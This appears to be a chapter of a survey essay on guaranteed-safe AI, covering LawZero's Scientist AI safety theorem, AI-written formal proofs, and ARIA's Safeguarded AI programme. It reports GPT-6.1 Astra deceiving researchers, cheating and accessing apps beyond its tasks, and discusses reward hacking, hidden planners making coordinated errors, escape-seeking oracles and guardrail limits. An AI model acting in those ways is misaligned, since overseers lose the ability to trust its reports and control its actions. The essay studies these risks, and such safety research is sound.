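This is a sensible way to separate truth from hearsay, but the argument assumes much of its conclusion. It assumes that the predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people will ask, and the result about false confidence follows from that in a few lines. It also assumes that the predictor will interpret a sentence such as "the pump is safe" as people do. The paper calls for experiments on this, such as checking whether answers stay the same when someone translates or rephrases the question.

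### Training that ignores consequences

The argument for safety depends on consequence invariance, the condition that training never rewards, penalises or selects a predictor because of what its answers would cause in the world. This rules out reinforcement learning from the effects of answers, and also less obvious feedback, such as releasing two versions of a predictor and keeping the one whose forecasts came true more often. The predictor can still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers.

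The mathematical definition uses symmetry. In one of the paper's examples, a number *z* moves up or down by 1 at each step. The probability that it moves up is whatever the predictor announces, within limits of 25 and 75 per cent, so every forecast within those limits is correct. A predictor with the goal of bringing *z* to 10 could announce 75 per cent whenever *z* was below 10 and 25 per cent whenever it was above, and still be accurate.

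The data do not favour either this world or its mirror image, in which up and down are swapped, so a consequence-invariant predictor must treat the two alike. If it outputs 75 per cent at *z* = 5, it must output 25 per cent at *z* = −5. Steering towards 10 would require 75 per cent at both points, so consequence invariance rules it out.

However, the condition doesn't rule out steering towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which the paper does not analyse. A predictor that is still learning will also make lopsided errors, so Bengio and colleagues require only that the training process treat a predictor and its mirror image alike.

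### The safety theorem

The predictor would operate behind a guardrail that relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm. Designers choose a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the estimated log-odds of that event by more than a set amount. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.) In the theorem, a predictor counts as dangerous if using it, even with this guardrail, raises the log-odds of the harmful event too far above what they would be if it never answered.

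To bound the chance of getting such a predictor, the proof sorts all possible predictors into bands according to how far they are from the posterior overall. It then uses two numbers:

- *R* is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's parameters are random.
- *C* is the largest factor by which training can increase that fraction within a band.

The theorem is that, at every step of training,

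probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

Suppose that in every band at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous, and that training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common. Then the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million, whichever band training ends up in. If training could make dangerous predictors a billion times more common, the bound would be 1, which guarantees nothing.

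The guarantee therefore depends on the size of *C* and *R*, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either directly. They argue that *C* should be small because no training signal points towards dangerous predictors, so training could favour them only by accident. They also argue that *R* should be tiny, and fall exponentially with the number of questions the predictor answers, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors.

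They illustrate this with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Suppose that seriously harming 100 users would require the guardrail to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of them, or 10,000 errors in all. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all of them is

0.01¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the paper offers the figure only to give a sense of scale, but the figure could be very misleading. Neural networks generalise, so a predictor that fails to recognise one kind of manipulation may approve all 10,000 messages for the same reason. If one predictor in a hundred has that blind spot, the fraction is 1 in 100. The paper's appendix accounts for this by counting only the *independent* errors that a harm requires, but nobody has yet established that number for any realistic harm.

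Measuring *R* directly is also impractical. Networks with random parameters hardly ever predict well, so sampling them would yield little data on the bands that contain good predictors. The paper reports no experiments but proposes training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar accuracy. Finding many dangerous predictors would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would not prove it.

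### Outside the theorem

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as "not an absolute guarantee". The theorem addresses only the danger that the predictor itself works towards a harmful goal. It doesn't cover misuse of an honest predictor, honest mistakes, attacks on the training data or interactions between several predictors. It also measures risk by the posterior, so it doesn't count dangers for which there is no evidence in the data.

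Safety over a long period requires a further assumption, because the guardrail checks one answer at a time and many small risks can add up. Suppose the harmful event has odds of one in a million and each answer raises the log-odds by 0.01. If the increases add, a thousand answers raise the log-odds by 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and brings the probability to about 2 per cent. The paper leaves it to designers to show that their guardrail prevents this accumulation.

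It also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe option. That is reasonable for most questions to a chatbot, but an insulin pump would need a safe default.

Because the guardrail relies on the same predictor that produces the answers, a single blind spot could both cause a harmful answer and let it through. *AI Safety* (2026) proposes using Scientist AI as one part of a larger system, with other checks that are at least partly independent of it. Before an AI agent installed a software patch, for example, the predictor would estimate the likely benefits and harms, and other controls would check the patch separately.

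### Predictions that change what they predict

Suppose a bank has a 10 per cent chance of failing if the predictor announces a low risk. If it announces a high risk, customers withdraw their money and the chance rises to 99 per cent. Both 10 and 99 per cent are then correct forecasts. A system rewarded for accuracy after the event would have a reason to announce 99 per cent and cause the failure, because a nearly certain outcome is easier to predict.

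LawZero's answer is to train the predictor only on hypothetical questions, such as "what would the chance of failure be if the system announced 10 per cent?" What happens after a real announcement never affects the current round of training. Separate code, called the scaffold, searches for announcements that would be correct once made. If it finds several, it chooses one by a written rule that people can audit, such as the lowest risk of harm.

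This removes the predictor's incentive to cause bank failures. But *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that the choice between several correct answers then moves to the scaffold. Whoever writes the rule for that choice is choosing between possible futures, though at least openly. In *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues also say that ensuring the hypothetical answers are accurate is still an open problem.

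### Hidden goals and hidden knowledge

Researchers worried about question-answering AI long before LawZero. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, noted that even a perfectly isolated system can influence the world through its answers. They assumed, as a worst case, that the system aimed to escape, and one of their designs let it choose only from a short list of answers believed to be safe. Bengio hopes to avoid the problem by training a system with no goals of its own.

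A critic can reply that a network might still develop a goal, because predicting people well requires modelling how they plan and deceive, and the network might start using the same methods itself. Bengio and colleagues answer that predicting a liar doesn't require lying. A hidden planner inside the network would do harm only by making coordinated errors about risk, and they expect predictors that make such errors to be rare. This argument is consistent, but it is only as strong as their estimates of *C* and *R*.

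A related problem is eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to report the information it holds. A network might have detected that a pump is faulty and still answer that it is safe. In LawZero's design, the explainer has to write out the statements behind a prediction, and the predictor gives each one a probability. These probabilities determine the answer, and training penalises inconsistencies among them. An explanation that only sounded good would therefore make the predictor less accurate.

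The paper accepts that this is only a partial solution, because a network may contain knowledge that it can't express in words. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie, and that this is enough for safety. It would be enough if missing knowledge always made the predictor less confident, because the guardrail could then err on the side of caution. But the guardrail wouldn't catch a predictor that is confident for the wrong reasons.

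### Users who build an agent

Anyone with access to a good predictor could turn it into an agent by writing a program that repeatedly queries it for what an expert would do next to reach some goal, carries out the answer and reports the result back. Bengio and colleagues described this danger in 2025 and proposed using a second copy of Scientist AI to block harmful questions and answers. They added that technical measures would not be enough without laws and treaties. Fornasiere and colleagues also proposed restricting access and stopping the public from asking how agents would behave, to prevent questions such as what an expert chemist would do to make an illegal drug.

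*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that a filter cannot reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful AI. LawZero's researchers agree that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it guards. But the paper questions the need for the untrusted system if a trusted one is just as capable and probably costs about the same to run.

One possible objection is that people want AI to act for them, which a predictor doesn't do. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours in 2026, reports that Bengio now believes the predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The published theorem doesn't cover such agents, and LawZero describes them as current research. Wiblin also mentions the criticism that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter, because leading companies are advancing quickly and matching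 them is expensive.

### Honesty, control and benefit

This line of work largely replaces transparency with honesty, since people don't need to understand the network if they have good reason to believe its answers. They can inspect the explainer's statements, but Bengio and colleagues expected many of the system's quick, intuitive judgements to remain as hard to interpret as an expert's. People exercise control through the guardrail and the scaffold, whose rules and risk limits they set.

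The theorem contains no measure of benefit. Its baseline is a system that withholds every answer, which by definition adds no risk but is also useless. The benefit has to come from the people who use the predictions. A predictor might estimate that an insulin pump has an 80 per cent chance of improving a patient's life, but the patient and doctor would still have to decide what counts as an improvement and whether the odds are good enough.

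## AI that writes proofs and the narrowing of the goal, 2025 to 2026

LawZero wants a guarantee about an AI system's answers. Over the same period, other researchers returned to a simpler kind of guarantee, proofs about software. The seL4 kernel and the HACMS helicopter had shown that such proofs work, but people needed years to write them. By 2026 AI systems could write many of them, and were also finding so many flaws in ordinary software that more people wanted proofs.

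### Theorems for a few hundred dollars

On 18 October 2026 an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, posed in 1991, about how long a wave can stay sharply focused. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019, and the model's proof covers every dimension. OpenAI had a version in the proof language Lean the next day.

The announcement, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, also included a proof that the exponential time hypothesis is false. According to this widely believed hypothesis, the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Many verification tools work by solving such puzzles, so the result may eventually speed them up, but only after much more research. It also undermines hundreds of papers that assumed the hypothesis to show that other problems are hard. Valid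 proofs in these papers can still lead to wrong conclusions because they rest on a false assumption, just as a valid proof about an insulin pump can mislead if it leaves out exercise.

Proofs have also become cheap. On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven. It fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. *On mass-produced math* estimates, very roughly, that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the total cost of finding ten earlier solutions at about $2,000.

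People now sometimes accept a proof before they understand it. In 2016 the computer scientist Henry Yuen proved a limit on how often players who share quantum entanglement can win many copies of a game at once. He left proving a much stronger limit as an open problem, and an OpenAI model solved it in 2026. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumed that the proof was correct because there was reportedly a Lean version, but he expected to need some time to digest it. Tegmark and Omohundro had argued in 2023 that people could rely on a proof without following it.

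### Programs that come with a proof

A proof about software is usually shallower than a proof of a famous conjecture but much more tedious, because a large program has thousands of small steps that could go wrong. The work on seL4 took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or about 340 lines per person per year, according to ARIA's May 2026 call for cybersecurity proposals, which gives a somewhat higher count than Fisher's.

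The call also reports results from a 2025 benchmark of "vericoding", in which a model receives a formal specification and must write a program and a proof that the program meets it. The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications in three languages. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus (a tool for Rust programs) and 27 per cent in Lean. Dafny's built-in prover fills in many steps that must be written out in a Lean proof, which probably explains part of the difference.

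Newer models should do better, but the 82 per cent result does not mean that AI could now verify 82 per cent of an operating system. Most benchmark tasks are short, self-contained programs, and the effort needed to prove a system correct has historically risen steeply with its size.

In a larger example from early 2026, the team at the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, used general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving to translate zlib into Lean. Zlib is a data compression library that almost every computer uses. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a letter by Nora Ammann in SoTA Letters, reports that the team also proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns exactly the original data.

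### Why the checker is hard to fool

Suppose a developer asks an AI system for a program that sorts lists, and tests the program on a hundred lists. The system could write a program that only stores the hundred right answers. This is "reward hacking", which means scoring well by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. If a checker must verify a proof that the program sorts every list, the system has to write a correct program to score well, because no program can store infinitely many answers. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple gives this as a reason to train AI on verified programming.

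The checker applies the same fixed rules to every proof, so an AI system can use any search method without making it easier for a false theorem to pass.

A checked proof can still mislead people if its author adds a false axiom, defines a familiar word in an unusual way, or exploits a bug in the checker. OpenAI's ten solutions came with some protection against this. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a file lists the axioms behind each result, and anyone can recheck the proofs with a separate program. A reader who wants to know whether the Lean theorems are the right ones has to read twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

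Somebody still has to read the formal statements. In the October release, 42 per cent of the 372 results came with complete Lean certificates, but four days later Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. These results were in pure mathematics, where people have usually already stated the problem precisely.

With software, the statement is harder to get right. The theorem about zlib requires that decompression return the original data, but not that compression make a file smaller, so a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it. The theorem also covers only files that the program compressed itself, whereas an attacker would probably send a corrupt file that no compressor had produced. Further theorems can deal with both problems, but someone has to notice the problems first.

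In the May 2026 version of ARIA's programme thesis, Ammann writes that as proof gets easier, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. She wants AI to help people write these too, which weakens the call for proposals' claim that using AI for speed doesn't require trusting it. The claim is true of proofs, but a proof checker gives no protection against an AI assistant that suggests a specification with a subtle gap, by mistake or on purpose. Ammann seems aware of this, since her open questions include how far the benefits of the approach depend on the AI being aligned and reliable.

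### Flaws that AI can find

In early 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity. A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could use the flaw to crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. Ammann's letter describes the method as almost mundane. The model had a little guidance from an expert and a short script that prompted it to read each file, look for something exploitable and check that the attack worked.

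Software makers can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do and fix them, and Ammann thinks they should. But a better flaw-finder helps attackers about as much as defenders, and defenders have to install each fix on old systems that are hard to shut down. Many organisations already have a backlog of fixes to install. Each fix removes only one flaw, and nobody knows how many are left.

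The call for proposals argues that defenders could have the advantage instead. A network attack sends bits to a machine and succeeds when they make the code do something its designers didn't intend. If people can specify everything the code should do and prove that it never does anything else, no such attack is possible. The "circumstances" a proof has to cover are then just the possible inputs, which are far more manageable than everything that could happen to a person's body.

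The argument is sound within its scope, but it doesn't cover an employee who gives away a password, a badly configured system, a supplier whose product has been tampered with, or an attack that measures a chip's power use. ARIA itself estimates that attacks that don't involve phishing, other manipulation of people or compromised suppliers account for only 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks. Specifying the code is also harder than it sounds, because its behaviour depends on the processor. Manufacturers usually describe processors in manuals of several hundred pages, and ambiguities are discovered when two chips built to the same manual behave differently.

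### Frontier models and the limits of testing

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had expected to launch in October, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that, in internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks. These faults were serious because the model was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

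Ordinary testing found the problem before any customer used the model, so the episode is partly a success for testing. It is less reassuring about models that pass, because a model that tries to deceive researchers may sometimes succeed, and the test results would then be wrong.

The cancellation strengthens the case for better evidence about AI, though not necessarily for proofs. In November OpenAI announced that four outside organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the terms, including a secure on-site workspace. The assessments inspect the same kind of system more deeply. No one has a formal definition of "doesn't deceive the researchers" that a verifier could apply to a large neural network.

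### ARIA's gatekeeper

ARIA's £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, initially aimed to prove things about powerful AI systems themselves. Dalrymple published the first version of its thesis in February 2024. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes the proposed gatekeeper as an AI that would understand the risks of other AI agents and keep those agents within agreed limits for a particular job, such as balancing an electricity grid.

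Dalrymple designed each of the programme's three parts to disprove a common objection:

- **Tools.** Sceptics said that nobody could formally specify what it means to be safe in the real world. The programme would build a language for world models, specifications and proofs, with software that experts in power grids or epidemics could use without being mathematicians.
- **Machine learning.** Even with a specification, it might cost too much to train AI that provably meets it. A team would train a controller for a complex simulated system and show that it had proven safety limits and also worked better than controllers without them.
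- **Applications.** Even if such AI existed, companies might prefer ordinary AI. The programme would therefore get at least one organisation to use a verified system in its everyday operations.

By the end, Dalrymple wanted a convincing demonstration in at least one narrow field where full use would be worth billions of pounds.

Dalrymple's larger hope was that developers and governments would agree to use the most capable AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. Those racing to build powerful AI might all prefer to go more slowly, but none wants to slow down alone. He used game theory to ask when they could reach such an agreement. In his simplified model, this depended on how long they would have to keep to it and how much money they could make in the meantime. He aimed for an agreement that would last less than 15 years and let them earn more than 5 per cent of what unrestricted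 AI would be worth. It could then be stable, because no party would gain by leaving while the others stayed. The demonstration mattered so much because every party would have to believe that the gatekeeper worked.

ARIA began by funding theory. Its *Funded projects* lists work on probability, logic and category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how systems fit together. The researchers were to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of the languages the rest of the programme would use.

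### The cancelled track

The machine-learning part was to give £18 million to one non-profit. ARIA first funded up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals. It cancelled the competition in November 2025, shortly before the proposals were due.

Dalrymple explained the decision in the interview with ARIA. Over the previous year, every leading model had been more capable than he expected. He thought companies would soon produce most of the abilities he had wanted a special team to develop, and that he would more likely than not choose nobody. When he mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, the officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple hadn't realised this was possible, but he quickly agreed, and ARIA moved the money to the tools.

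This decision seems reasonable for general skills such as writing proofs, and the mathematical results of 2026 support it. It is less clear that the decision is right for everything the team was meant to do. The 2024 plan was to train neural networks so that they would be easy to verify, and commercial competition gives companies little reason to do that. Their models have become better at proving things about other programs, but that doesn't make the models easier to verify.

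In the first half of 2026 ARIA also cancelled the second round of projects applying the work to physical systems, but let the first-round projects finish. According to its programme page, ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way of giving people access to powerful AI than an ordinary chatbot. This plan assumed that companies might keep AI with dangerous uses off the open market, but by 2026 they had made such AI openly available. A gatekeeper limits only the AI systems behind it, so it offers little protection from someone who can get a similar model elsewhere.

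Dalrymple became an adviser, and Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director. ARIA also had a new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS at DARPA.

### What the programme promises now

According to Ammann's thesis of May 2026, the programme changed direction because AI had advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. It would instead try to make society resilient enough to withstand AI-enabled attacks, whether or not developers cooperated.

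| | 2024 thesis | May 2026 thesis |
|---|---|---|
| What the proofs are about | An AI system acting in a model of its surroundings | Mainly software that AI helps to write, with physical systems to follow |
| Where the AI comes from | A specially funded team adapts leading models | Whatever models are available |
| First applications | Power grids, clinical trials, supply chains, telecoms | Cybersecurity |
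| How this would reduce the danger from AI | Developers agree to use powerful AI only through gatekeepers | Important systems become harder to attack |

The planned tools are still ambitious. Ammann wants a database that lets many AI agents work on the same proof at once and accepts a theorem only after checking its proof. She also wants it to store "neural certificates". The backup rule for the insulin pump illustrates how these work. Finding the quantity *G* − 2*I*, the wearer's glucose minus twice the insulin still to act, takes some thought, but checking that the rule keeps it at 4 or more is easy. For a power grid, nobody may be able to find a suitable formula by hand. AI could instead train a small neural network to play the same role, and a verifier would check the network.

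Another part of the programme is about who chooses the specifications. Ammann wants ways for people to deliberate about acceptable risks, and hopes the result will be close to what the affected public would endorse on reflection. This loosely resembles Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition, except that here people would do the reflecting themselves.

ARIA offered £20 million for cybersecurity. It planned to give three to six "blue teams" about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build important software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. Each team works in eight-week cycles. It spends six weeks building and verifying something, then an independent red team that has watched the whole process spends a week trying to break it. In the last week, the blue team studies the results and chooses a new target.

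The schedule shows how much ARIA is relying on AI. A typical team has two to four people, and at the speed of the seL4 project, four people would verify about 160 lines of code in six weeks. ARIA expects teams to spend an average of up to £200,000 each per cycle on computing and to attempt "production-grade" components. In 2025 Dalrymple suggested a verified firewall to protect internet connections between parts of a power grid, a water system or an air traffic control network. Other possible targets include proof checkers and the software that runs AI models.

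The red team is the best part of the design, because an attacker who breaks into a verified program has found either a gap in the specification, which the proof can't reveal, or a false assumption. HACMS had used attackers in the same way, but over years instead of weeks.

### Results so far

By October 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. It had not yet announced a finished verified system or a red team's report, which is not surprising because the projects were due to start in September and can run until November 2027. In December the funding page was still inviting more teams to apply.

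The original applications have made some progress. A group working on the supply of medicines interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library of mathematical models of how supply chains work, and is looking for ways to use the models with companies. The 2024 plan required models of this kind, but a model is only one of the three components of guaranteed safe AI, and ARIA has not announced a proof that an AI system is safe in any of these models.

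Most of the evidence that AI can write verified software comes from outside ARIA's programme, from the vericoding benchmark and the work on zlib. If ARIA's projects succeed, they will show whether this works for software that people depend on and that experts are trying to break.

### Retreat or first step

One can read this history as a retreat. In 2024 Dalrymple wanted an upper limit on the chance that a powerful AI system would do harm, but in 2026 the programme mainly offers proofs about programs. GPT-6.1 Astra illustrates the difference. If it had run on a computer with a verified permission system and the right rules, it could not have opened apps without permission. But it could still have lied to the researchers through a channel it was allowed to use, or misused any app it had permission to open.

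After two years and a large part of the programme's money, the dispute over whether people can write good enough models of the physical world is about where it was. Ammann and Dalrymple cited the speed of AI progress and the politics of gatekeepers as reasons for the retreat, not a failure to model a power grid, so the retreat is not evidence that the critics were right about world models. The programme did not prove them wrong either, because ARIA cancelled the second round of applications, which might have tested the idea in a real organisation.

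Defenders answer that proofs about software come first anyway. A gatekeeper is itself a program, and an AI that could break into the gatekeeper's computer or fool its proof checker would not need to satisfy the specification. Verified isolation and a reliable checker are therefore useful for any later version of the plan. They also help if no later version arrives, since a verified firewall makes a power station safer from human attackers too. Outsiders can test claims about such software within weeks, while a claim about the risk from a superintelligent system might be impossible to test until it is too late.

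This argument is convincing for controllability. An AI system can't cross a verified boundary as long as the assumptions about the hardware hold, and several boundaries together may limit a system quite tightly. I would not extend the argument to beneficence, and neither thesis really does.

A company with a perfect firewall can still sell something harmful, and no number of additional firewalls would prove that people are better off.

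Ammann lists controllers for medical devices among possible later targets. For an insulin pump, AI could probably now write a limit on the hourly dose and prove it easily. A proof about the wearer's glucose would still need a model of the wearer, which experts would have to build and test on patients. ARIA is considering another call for applications in 2027, and whether it funds such models will indicate how much of the 2024 plan survives.
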